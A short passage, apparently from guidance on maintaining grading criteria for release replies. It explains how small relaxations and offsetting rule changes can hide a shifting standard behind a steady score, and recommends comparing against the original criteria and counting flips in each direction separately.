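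Small changes to the criteria can add up. Five relaxations worth two points each may all look reasonable in the log, so the team should compare the current criteria with the first version as well as the previous one. It should also count the release replies that went from fail to pass separately from those that went from pass to fail. Otherwise, a stricter rule about delivery dates could offset a looser one about guarantees, and the score would stay at 87% even though the standard had changed.
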